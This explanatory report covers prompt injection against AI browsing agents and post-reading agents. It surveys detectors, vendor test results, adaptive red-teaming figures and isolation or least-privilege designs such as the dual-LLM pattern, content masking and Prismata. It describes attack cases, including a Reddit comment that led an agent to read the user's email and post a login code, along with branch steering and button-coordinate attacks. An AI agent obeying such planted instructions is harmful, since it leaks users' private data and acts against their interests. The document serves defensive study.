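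Training adds almost nothing to the cost of reading a page, but developers have to keep repeating it. OpenAI gave Atlas a newly trained model in December 2025 after its own testers found a new class of attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Cheap models have now improved too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work such as sorting complaints.

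Ranking instructions by source only helps if the model identifies the source correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, is better than its predecessor at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results but worse at resisting those in text that users paste in, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). When someone pastes a comment thread into a chat, strangers' words reach the model as part of the user's own message. A system that sorts complaints could have the same problem if its software inserts each complaint into the user's turn.

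Models also follow instructions that they can recognize as hostile. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once assigning an ordinary task. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 74% of those the same model flagged the page in the other test. Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on 15.8% of pages, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%.

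In measuring these rates, the researchers told each model to finish everything without pausing for confirmation, and they counted any degree of compliance with the planted instruction, even adopting a tone that only the attacker had asked for. The rates therefore overstate how often an attacker would achieve a harmful goal. Still, the gap between recognizing an attack and resisting it is a reason not to rely on a model's answer about whether a page is safe.

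### Marking text as untrusted

With spotlighting, the software uses markers to set a page's text apart before adding it to the model's context. The developer tells the model in its standing instructions to treat marked text as material to read, never as orders. Microsoft uses the technique together with a detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting changes only the model's input, so it needs no training, and it lengthens each request only slightly.

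Markers that identify where text came from would have addressed part of the flaw that Brave found in Comet. But they are only more text in the same context, and the model may disregard them. They also don't settle what the agent should do with the text, which is a problem when the user wants the agent to act on advice from a thread.

Markers can also get lost, for example when an agent that sorts complaints saves its summary of a post in the customer database. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues treat anything a model has written about untrusted content as possibly tainted, so their detector examines the raw page and ignores any summary of it.

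### How BrowseSafe screens a page

BrowseSafe is Perplexity's detector for Comet. Its developers label every tool that can return outside material, such as one that fetches a web page or an email. When the agent uses a labeled tool, the system splits the result into pieces and scores them in parallel while the agent's model plans its next step. If the detector flags any piece, the system withholds the whole page and gives the agent a notice instead. The notice omits the page's contents so the attack cannot influence the agent while it explains the attack to the user.

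The team built 14,719 sample pages by wrapping anonymized text from real websites in generated page code, and planted an instruction in about half of them. They also added harmless elements that resemble attacks, because earlier versions of the detector had simply memorized the vocabulary of injections. They trained the detector on 11,039 samples and tested it on the other 3,680.

BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the hostile test pages. The researchers report a 1% false-alarm rate for the setting they used, but their balanced accuracy (0.912) implies about 1.7%. BrowseSafe took less than a second per page, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds in most settings, which is too slow for someone waiting on a summary.

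The BrowseSafe detector did well on websites it had never seen. It did much worse on attacks in parts of the page that the researchers had left out of its training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. The security company Lasso later reported that 36% of its attacks got past BrowseSafe within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

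In October 2026 Chen and colleagues, most of them also at Perplexity, published a successor trained on a larger collection. Of the 38,675 hostile pages in that collection, 32,187 carry injections from pages that a deployed browsing agent had read. About a fifth of those (6,955) were forums, social profiles or social feeds. This partly fills the gap that the public web scans left on social networks, but the researchers don't report how many pages the agent read in total, so the data don't show how often it met an injection.

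The new detector is small and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, at least a hundred times less than a leading general model. It also beat all the leading general models on the test, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate depends on the format of the page it receives: 1.4% for HTML, 5.8% for the accessibility tree and 7.4% for Markdown, a simplified text format. A stricter setting cuts the Markdown rate to 0.9%, but by the paper's figures it also lowers the share of attacks caught from about 94% to about 84%.

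General models raise many more false alarms when they screen pages. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among them, flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but it missed more attacks. The harmless pages were copies of the hostile ones with the injection removed, so they may contain more command-like text than an average page. False alarm rates could therefore be lower in everyday browsing.

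### Why posts are hard to screen

On social media, a detector has to distinguish commands addressed to an AI system from the many commands people address to each other. When Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues added three harmless lookalike elements to a page, the average accuracy of the detectors they tested dropped from 90.2% to 81.2%. Those detectors were also better at finding instructions hidden in a page's code than instructions in its visible text, where comments appear.

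Posts are short, so a detector has little context to work with. In a long article about home repairs, "turn it off first" clearly refers to an appliance. When those four words are an entire reply in a thread, a detector can tell what "it" means only from the post above. Sarcasm makes this harder, because people who write sarcastic commands mean the opposite of what they write.

Many posts also discuss prompt injection. Security researchers and some agents on Moltbook have quoted attacks to warn about them, and X users still joke by telling suspected bots to ignore their instructions. Even a human reviewer would find it hard to decide whether a detector should flag the joke, because its author means no harm but an agent that reads it might obey it.

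The result also depends on whether the software withholds the whole thread or only the flagged comments. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments and its errors are independent. If the browser withholds a thread whenever any comment is flagged, it will withhold 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, of harmless threads with forty comments, like the one about dishwashers. Removing only the flagged comments avoids this, but the summary will leave out some opinions.

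### One hostile post in 10,000

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms are false, even if it flags only a small share of harmless posts. Suppose a brand monitor reads a million posts, of which 1 in 10,000 is hostile, and its detector performs on posts as BrowseSafe did on pages, catching 84.1% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless content. It would flag about 84 hostile posts and about 10,000 harmless ones.

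| | Posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,083 alarms, of which only 84, or one in 120, are real. An employee who spent thirty seconds on each alarm would work for 84 hours and find one hostile post an hour. Another 16 hostile posts would still have reached the agent undetected. With the 1.7% false alarm rate that BrowseSafe's published figures imply, only about one alarm in 200 would be real.

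If p is the share of posts that are hostile, r the share of those that the detector catches and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). For half the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 12,000. A much larger share of alarms is real where attacks are common. If 2% of posts were hostile, which is within the range for Moltbook's first weeks, about 63% of the alarms would be real.

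BrowseSafe's own test couldn't reveal this problem. Almost 98% of its alarms there were correct, but about half of the test pages were hostile.

Perplexity's live data came closer to the example. To find material for the new collection, Chen and colleagues started with about 603,000 pages that a classifier had flagged while the agent was browsing, and added others that matched certain phrases. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 pages. Three AI models then voted on each page and confirmed an injection on 58,036 of them (5.3%). Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of the pages it flagged would have contained an injection. The models' votes can also be wrong, and Perplexity may have deliberately made the classifier oversensitive.

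How much a false alarm matters depends on the agent's task and what happens to the flagged post. A timeline summarizer can silently skip 1% of posts with very little loss, but a complaint sorter that does the same may miss a report of a flooded kitchen. A company could reasonably prefer to send flagged complaints to an employee. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, screening every page reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

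### What the laboratories report for browser use

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures, mainly in its system cards, which describe a model's safety tests. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browsing agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts without extra protection and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. These rates are per attempt, so the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

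The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, from July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but the sample is small. If the scenarios were independent and typical, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

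OpenAI and Google have disclosed less. A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks through connectors to other services, and that Google had published no injection figures for its Gemini 3 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6 show few failures when attacks come through the chat and more when they come through tools and outside content, as social media posts do.

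The best comparison across companies comes from a competitor. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. They started with injections from their collection and made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack after each failure.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 in a browser | 100 adaptive attempts per environment | 8.0% of attempts; 1.4% with improved safeguards |
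| Anthropic, Opus 5 in a browser | Attack 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gray Swan, a security firm, Opus 5 as a general agent | 15 attempts | 2.0%; Opus 4.8 had 5.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 | First attempt; up to 64 adaptive attempts | 2.1%; 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | The same | 0.5%; 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 2.9%; 92.9% |

Of the seven models tested, GPT-5.5 best resisted the unchanged injections, but attacks succeeded on two-thirds of its tasks once the attacker could revise the injections. Many of these successes only corrupted an answer. Where the attacker had to change something, such as a file or a message, the final success rates were 7.9% for Sonnet 5, 28.5% for GPT-5.5 and 83.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were not tested, so newer models may do considerably better.

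The researchers also put their own detector in front of another Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original hostile pages, but after 64 attempts the attacks succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without it. The detector slowed the attacker down, which helps if each attempt costs money or risks exposure.

### Whether a low rate is good enough

Vendors can fairly argue that the risk has fallen steeply. Safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in the browser by more than four-fifths, and within months a newer model passed 129 browser scenarios without a failure. Vendors also always combine defenses. An attack has to get past the detector and then the model's training, and the product may still ask the user to confirm an action.

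Critics respond that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee safety. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that defenses of this kind make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of attack, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. Adaptive testing supports this view. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. Several of these researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the disagreement isn't simply between vendors and outsiders.

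Retries made attacks on older Claude models much more likely to succeed. In a Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two rates would have been 38% and more than 99%. The actual rates were lower, presumably because no variation of the attack worked on some tasks. Success rates were higher against Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a different setting from browser use. VentureBeat reports 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by then with safeguards.

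These testers see how the agent responds to every attempt, while an attacker who plants a comment on a social network usually doesn't know which agents read it or what they did. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial browser and practice on it in private, so for a widely sold product it is safer to assume that attackers have tested and revised their attack before posting it.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its emphasis has since changed. In March 2026 it compared the problem to social engineering, in which a con artist talks an employee into a mistake, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). The comparison is consistent with the earlier admission. Companies train their staff to spot fraud but still require a second signature on large payments because they expect someone to be fooled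 eventually.

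## Can an agent use posts without being exposed to instructions in them?

Content isolation assumes that any model that reads a stranger's post may obey instructions in it. The designer therefore gives that model no tools, and keeps the post out of the context of the separate model that clicks, types and sends. This works much better for some tasks than others, because the acting model has to work without having read the posts.

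### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to Willison (2023), who proposed splitting an assistant into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software with no language model, carries material between them.

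Willison's example is an email. For a request to summarize the thread about dishwashers, the same steps would be:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and asks for the thread.
2. The controller fetches the thread, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
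4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads it.

The privileged model has handled the thread without receiving any of its text. If a comment contains an instruction to open the user's email, only the quarantined model processes it, and that model cannot open anything. The comment can still distort the summary, much as the transfer description did at Bunq.

The split does not protect private data that the quarantined model reads alongside hostile text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case where the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email with access to the user's private notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in the draft, and the agent then sends the draft as planned. A complaint sorter would have the same weakness if its quarantined model read the complaint and the customer's record together.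 Willison's own rule is that a system that mixes untrusted content with private data must not output links to external sites or images loaded from them, because either can carry data out.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

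### Why free-text answers reopen the channel

A privileged model that sees only names like VAR1 cannot make decisions that depend on a post's content, which a complaint sorter has to do routinely. Giving the privileged model a summary written by the quarantined model would expose it to injection again, because an instruction planted in a post can make the quarantined model repeat that instruction in its summary. The privileged model would then read the instruction with all its tools available. Willison warns that any text the quarantined model writes is as dangerous as the text it has read.

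He allowed an exception for cases where the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that its answer exactly matches one of those categories before passing it on.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception to four types of answer that have no room for a sentence: whole numbers, decimals, yes or no, and a choice from a list that the developer has vetted. Even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, it can return a wrong number but not an order to delete the user's files, because the software rejects any answer of the wrong type. The paper also caps the number of values in one answer, since a model might decode a long series of numbers into text.

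In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each product review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. Reviewers can still lie about a product, but Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading content from the problem they set out to solve because it doesn't change the agent's task.

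*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build a resistant agent, including the dual-LLM design. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile post can still do |
|---|---|---|
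| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model does not read it |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of a message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each item, and a later step combines the restricted results | Misreport itself |
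| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text, and the privileged model handles the result as a restricted value or an unread variable | Corrupt that result |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request from the context once it has served its purpose | Little, if the post got in because the user pasted it into the request |

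Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building each agent for a specific application. The complaint sorter and the brand monitor fit that advice well, since a developer knows in advance what each has to find out about a post. A browsing agent is harder to protect because its user may ask for anything.

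### How Untrusted Content Masking works

A browsing agent also has to see the page to use it, and on a social network the reply button sits directly under a stranger's comment. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that separates controls like the reply button from such comments before the agent sees the page. The defense works in four steps.

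First, someone labels the parts of the page that hold untrusted content. Ideally the site's owner does this, since they know which components display what users write. Nikolić and colleagues labeled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site, because one rule can cover every comment. A language model can also propose the rules from the page's structure.

The browser then replaces each labeled part with a placeholder that shows a name and number, such as "comment 3". The agent still sees the layout, the menus and the buttons. It can tell that a thread has forty comments and sort them by date, but it cannot read them. Software also masks comments that load later.

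To learn something about a masked comment, the agent sends a question to a quarantined model. It has to name the placeholder, ask in plain language and specify the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a list. The quarantined model reads only that comment. It writes out its reasoning before answering, but the software discards the reasoning and forwards the answer only if it is of the requested type. The agent may ask at most five questions about each element and offer at most ten options in a list, and its instructions forbid it to reconstruct hidden text by guessing.

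Some questions, such as what feature someone is requesting, can't be answered with these types. If the agent reports that it cannot finish the task, the system offers it a quarantined model that may answer in free text. The user sees the agent's question, the original text and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before the agent receives it.

Prismata, the defense by Villa and colleagues, also hides page content that a task does not need, but adds limits on the agent's actions.

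### What the tests found

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a forum, a bank and a webmail service, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half of the 100 tasks required information from masked content. Three agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. A typical task cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much with masking, depending on the agent and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to process.

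The evaluation also included 41 task templates on GitLab, a real application with far more complicated pages. The agents solved most of these with restricted answers alone. They gave up on four templates, all of which needed free text such as a contributor's name or email address. With user-approved text, they did as well as unprotected agents.

The security test used WASP's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, with stronger attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The agent had to read a problem report and choose between two comments based on what the report said, so it could not ignore the planted text. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4, 8% when it had a warning in its instructions, and 0% with masking.

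With only 12 goals, 17% is about two goals, so the rates for the unprotected agent are rough. The zero is more reliable because, if the labels are right, the design kept the agent from ever seeing the planted text. The test mainly confirms that the software had no obvious leak. It did not include WASP's copy of Reddit. It also did not count attacks that only made the quarantined model give the wrong yes or no. The design does not prevent these attacks, and they would have led the agent to post the wrong comment.

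The guarantee assumes that the site's owner puts nothing hostile in the parts that the agent can see. This is reasonable for a large social platform, which gains nothing from attacking its users' agents. The guarantee also assumes that every element an outsider can influence carries a label. On a social network, that includes display names, community titles, image descriptions and link previews as well as the posts. When Nikolić and colleagues left the report's description unmasked, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether that is better than the 8% for a simple warning.

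### The complaint sorter: 36 possible answers

A complaint sorter can use the same principle without masking any web page, because its software receives each post as a separate record. For every post, a quarantined model fills in three fields:

- **Category:** product fault, delivery, billing, account, feedback or other.
- **Urgency:** low, normal or high.
- **Refund requested:** yes or no.

The sorter's acting model receives only these fields and an internal case number. A post can therefore pass it only one of 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations of values, which is log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes similar reasoning in FIDES, an agent security system that can let yes-or-no and fixed-list values through because their possible influence is bounded. FIDES's developers left that option off in their evaluation.

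Allowing only 36 combinations of answers (5.2 bits) limits what an attacker can say to the agent, but the harm depends on what the company has each combination trigger. Suppose an attacker's post is marked as an urgent billing problem with a refund request. The attack takes a few minutes of an employee's time if that combination moves the case to the top of their queue, but it gives the attacker money if the refund is paid automatically. The developer can list all 36 combinations and decide what each one triggers.

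The original post goes into the customer database, in a field that agents cannot open. The employee who takes the case reads it there, as plain text with inactive links, before anyone sends a reply, pays a refund or changes an account. Employees also read every post in the "other" category, since the list of categories will never cover every dishwasher problem.

The one-line summary that many listening tools add to the case also belongs in the protected field, because a model wrote it after reading the post. The author's display name belongs there too. Every agent that later opens the record must respect the same boundary. In the Salesforce attacks, the stranger's text sat in an ordinary database field until an agent with access to other customers' data read it. A protected field would have kept the instructions from that agent, but then the agent could not have answered a salesperson's question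 about what the lead had written.

Sorting each post in a fresh context also protects the other customers. A hostile post can cause its own misfiling, but it cannot lower the urgency assigned to another customer's post about a flooded kitchen.

### The brand monitor: 12 hostile posts among 400

Suppose a brand monitor collects 400 posts, and an attacker wrote 12 of them. A quarantined model rates each post separately as positive, neutral or negative, and ordinary software counts the results. The attacker controls at most 12 ratings, so they can change the share of negative posts by at most 3 percentage points. If 60 of the other 388 posts are negative, the monitor reports between 60 and 72 negative posts, or 15% to 18%.

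An attacker who used 12 posts to trick the model into negative ratings of a brand would achieve no more than one who posted 12 ordinary complaints about it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about product reviews, where a planted instruction can achieve no more than a glowing review would.

If the monitor instead puts all 400 posts into one context and asks for an overview, one post may change how the model describes the other 399. Rating posts separately costs more, because the software has to make 400 short requests and repeat the instructions in each.

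A shift of 3 percentage points can still matter near a threshold. If the monitor alerts staff once 17% of posts are negative, the attacker's 12 posts determine whether the alert goes out. A company can reduce this problem by having someone read the posts behind an alert before acting on it.

Isolation also does not protect against mass posting, which works without instructions. If 60 of 400 genuine posts are negative, adding 280 fake complaints raises the negative share to 50%. Counting authors instead of posts helps somewhat, but an attacker with enough accounts can defeat that too. The Moltbook operation that used 136 names would still have counted as 136 authors. Only the platform can do much about such accounts.

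Staff usually want an explanation along with the percentages. A model that sees only the counts can write that complaints about leaks doubled since last week, and the software can add a few original posts below for people to read. The report covers only the topics on the developer's list, so if customers start complaining about something new, the "other" category grows and an employee has to find out why.

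### Correct form, wrong answer

Restricted types keep instructions out of the acting model's context, but an answer of the right type can still be false. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a dual-LLM design fixes which steps an agent can take and their order, but hostile content can still influence the values those steps use. If the plan contains a choice, a false answer can select the branch the attacker wants, which the paper calls branch steering. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) argues that a single bit can be enough to do this.

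Such an attack can make the agent pick the wrong item. Nikolić and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to invite a colleague to a specific project. The project names are masked, so the agent asks whether each project in the list is the right one and acts on the first yes. If it gets a false yes for the attacker's project, it sends the invitation there. An agent looking for a friend's account among masked search results on a social network would run the same risk.

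This is harder than planting an instruction because the attacker has to guess the user's task and get an item into the list. As a simple countermeasure, Nikolić and colleagues suggest that the agent check every candidate and treat two matches as a sign of tampering.

Planted content can also do harm when a model returns only numbers. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on an agent whose plan was fixed in advance but which relied on a quarantined model to find buttons on the screen. The agent's task was to upvote a certain post on Postmill, the forum software behind several test copies of Reddit. In four of five runs, planted content made the model return valid coordinates for another post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it. Secure-CUA prevents this by locating buttons on a masked copy of the screen, where the planted content is not visible.

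Seip and colleagues tested wrong values on a larger scale. In 78 tasks, 40 of them on a copy of Reddit, the attacker replaced something the user needed, such as a colleague's address or the link to a software add-on. Attacks succeeded on 43.6% of tasks against one unprotected model and 38.5% against another. No attack succeeded against their own agent when it had to check each value against a source the attacker could not influence, such as the user's request, a contact book or official documentation. They did not run Untrusted Content Masking on these tasks. It has no answer type for links or addresses, so it would have had to ask the user to approve many of the values.

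Checking values also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On 99 harmless tasks from the masking study's websites, the protected agent completed about 50%, while an unprotected one completed more than 90%. Many of the failures occurred because no trusted source could confirm the information. This would be a serious handicap on social media, because people often read posts for things that are recorded nowhere else, such as whether a dishwasher is noisy after a year of use. Google DeepMind's CaMeL controls where a value may go but does not check whether it is true. Willison welcomed CaMeL in 2025 because it addresses a flaw in his own pattern.

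### Tasks that need the words themselves

Agents need free text more often on a forum than in a shop. Choudhary and colleagues let their agent request either restricted answers or free text while it did ordinary tasks on four sites. On Postmill, the forum, 54% to 85% of its requests were for free text, depending on the model. On the shopping site, 74% to 79% were for restricted answers. The free-text shares probably overstate the need somewhat, because an agent is likely to request free text more often than necessary when it is available.

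Asking the user to approve each text would be tiring. Across the four sites, the agent made an average of 11 requests per task, slightly under half of them for text, so the user would face about five approvals per task. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Seip and colleagues object to user approval for the same reason.

Secure-CUA lets an agent use text without reading it. Before each action, the acting model writes a short program that states what to ask about the masked content and where each answer may go. If the answer is free text, the acting model receives only a reference to it, and the software inserts the text when the action runs. An agent can copy a customer's review into a product description this way, and any instruction in the review becomes part of the description.

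With this protection, the agents took about three times as long and completed 53.6% of 400 tasks, compared with 55.1% without it. These figures are averages over three models and five runs each. Choudhary and colleagues tested the agents only on harmless tasks and rely on the design for security. They also say the design does not guarantee correct answers.

Text that an agent copies without reading may still reach another agent that does read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a tampered email draft can carry an injection to the user's coworkers. If an agent that sorts complaints quotes a hostile post in a message to the repair team, and the team's own assistant reads its messages without isolation, the attack starts again in that assistant.

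A timeline summarizer is relatively easy to protect if its summary goes only to a person, even though it needs free text. The quarantined model reads the thread and writes the summary, the software displays it without active links or images, and the acting model never sees it. A hostile comment can then distort the summary but can't affect anything else. This protection becomes a limitation when the user wants the agent to act on the thread, for example by replying to the most helpful comment. The acting model can use scores to pick a comment, but it can't write a sensible reply to text it hasn't read. The quarantined model could draft the reply from the thread alone, with no private data to leak, but the user would have to check the draft before it was posted.

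For some requests, following a stranger's instructions is the task. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow the instructions on the screen. No check can separate the wanted instructions from the unwanted ones, because the user has not said what the result should be. Their system asks the user to make such requests more specific. Someone who wants an agent to fix a setting by following a forum thread would have to name the setting first, and could then let the agent look for the steps in the manufacturer's documentation.

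## Can limits on what an agent may do contain the damage?

Some agents have to read posts in full to do their work, and a few hostile posts will get past any training or filter. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access and actions its current task needs, limits the harm when that happens. Most browsing agents start with far more access than that, because they work inside the user's own browser and can do almost anything there that the user can.

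### A timeline summarizer with fewer powers

In Brave's attack on Comet, one Reddit comment made the agent read the user's mail and post a login code in the thread. Any of three simple limits would have interfered with that attack.

The strongest limit is to run the summarizer logged out, in a separate browser that holds none of the user's cookies. The agent may still follow the comment's instructions, but the mail site will show it a login page, and it can't reply on Reddit without an account. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of isolation as a measure developers could adopt quickly. It makes this agent much less useful, because only logged-in users have a personal timeline. Trail of Bits suggests letting users log in again inside the isolated browser when a task requires it. If the user logged in there to Reddit but not to Gmail, the agent could read the timeline but not the mail.

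A summarizer that cannot post cannot leak data through a post, which is the method Brave used. It can still open the user's email, though, and any web request it makes might send the contents to an outside server.

A summarizer that cannot open other sites cannot reach the user's email, but it can still reach everything on the platform, including direct messages. In Trail of Bits' Instagram attack, Instagram's own chat was one of the ways to leak private messages.

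| Limit | Effect on the mail attack | What a hostile post can still cause | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs logged out | Fails, with no mail to read and no account to post from | A false summary, or a leak of the chat with the agent | The personal timeline |
| Cannot post | Cannot use the thread, but may send the data another way | A leak of anything the user's accounts show | Replies and votes |
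| Cannot open other sites | Fails, because the mail is out of reach | A leak of direct messages through the platform | Checking a post against other sources |
| Cannot post or open other sites | Fails | A false summary | All of the previous two |

Someone who only wants a summary loses very little with the setup in the last row. The agent stays logged in and can read the whole timeline, but it cannot send anything out, provided the ban covers every request it can trigger.

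Software outside the model has to enforce limits on what an agent may do, because telling the model not to post only adds another instruction to the context, where a hostile comment competes with it. The software also has to check more than the agent's commands. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that the same click command may read an email or delete it, depending on what is at that spot on the page. When they blocked an agent's command for going directly to a certain site, the agent got there through a search engine. Recent designs therefore check the elements of a page, the sites an agent visits, the requests its browser sends, or a program that it has to follow.

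### Prismata: a decision for every button

Prismata (Villa and Tan, July 2026) identifies which elements of each page the current task needs and requires no work from the site's owner.

The defense begins with an action gate. For each button, link and form field, the software extracts the chain of DOM elements leading from the root of the page to that element. A language model receives this path and the user's task, and decides whether the task needs the element. If the user wants a summary of a thread, the model should rule out the button for changing the account's email address. A hostile comment elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision, because the model never receives it.

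Some buttons sit inside strangers' content, such as a reply link within a comment, so the path to them may contain hostile text. Prismata therefore has a second step, which labels each region by who wrote it: the site's developers, its users, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside source such as an advertiser. A model reads down from the root, labeling each layer before it sees the next. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything underneath as user content without reading it. The software then removes user content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only.

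The stricter of the two results holds. For each element,

cap = min(gate, label),

where the capability ranges from removed, through read-only, to usable. If the gate allows a reply link but the label makes its region read-only, the agent cannot click the link. Ordinary code enforces the result and rejects any forbidden action before it reaches the browser, so an attacker has to mislead both steps to gain a button.

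Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites that includes a Reddit-style forum. The main attacks were pop-ups containing an offer of a shortcut, a notice that the agent's task was complete, or a command to disregard its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
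| Attack success rate, average of three pop-ups | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| User's tasks completed without an attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The loss of 3.3 percentage points without an attack amounts to about one in nine of the tasks that this rather weak agent could do.

Pop-ups are also easier to handle than comments. Prismata can remove a pop-up because hardly any task needs one, but it has to leave comments readable for a summarizer. A closer test used the 21 attacker goals from WASP, Meta's benchmark. Only one attack succeeded without Prismata, by changing the email address on the user's account, and none succeeded with it, but a single success is too few for a comparison. In another test, attackers who adapted their pop-ups to the defense failed on all 20 tasks, though if their true success rate were 14%, they would still fail on all 20 about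 one time in twenty.

The gate works best if strangers' text rarely lies on the path to a button. To find out how often it does, Villa and Tan collected 5,664 pages from a public web archive and from recordings of browsing tasks. Language models identified 90,408 paths to untrusted content on these pages. Only 1,086 of these paths (1.2%) contained something the agent could act on. In all but 94 of those cases, a heading or similar cue came first, so the second step could label the region in time. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, which should change nothing on a well-built site when an agent follows them, leaving 15 cases, or 0.017% of all the paths.

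The 1.2% comes from a broad mix of popular sites. The figure could be much higher on a social network, where nearly every post has its own reply, like and share buttons. Prismata may also be too strict for such pages. If a site places the reply button inside the comment's region, the second step makes the button read-only, and an agent asked to reply can't. Some tasks require both strangers' content and full powers over it, and Villa and Tan leave these to future work.

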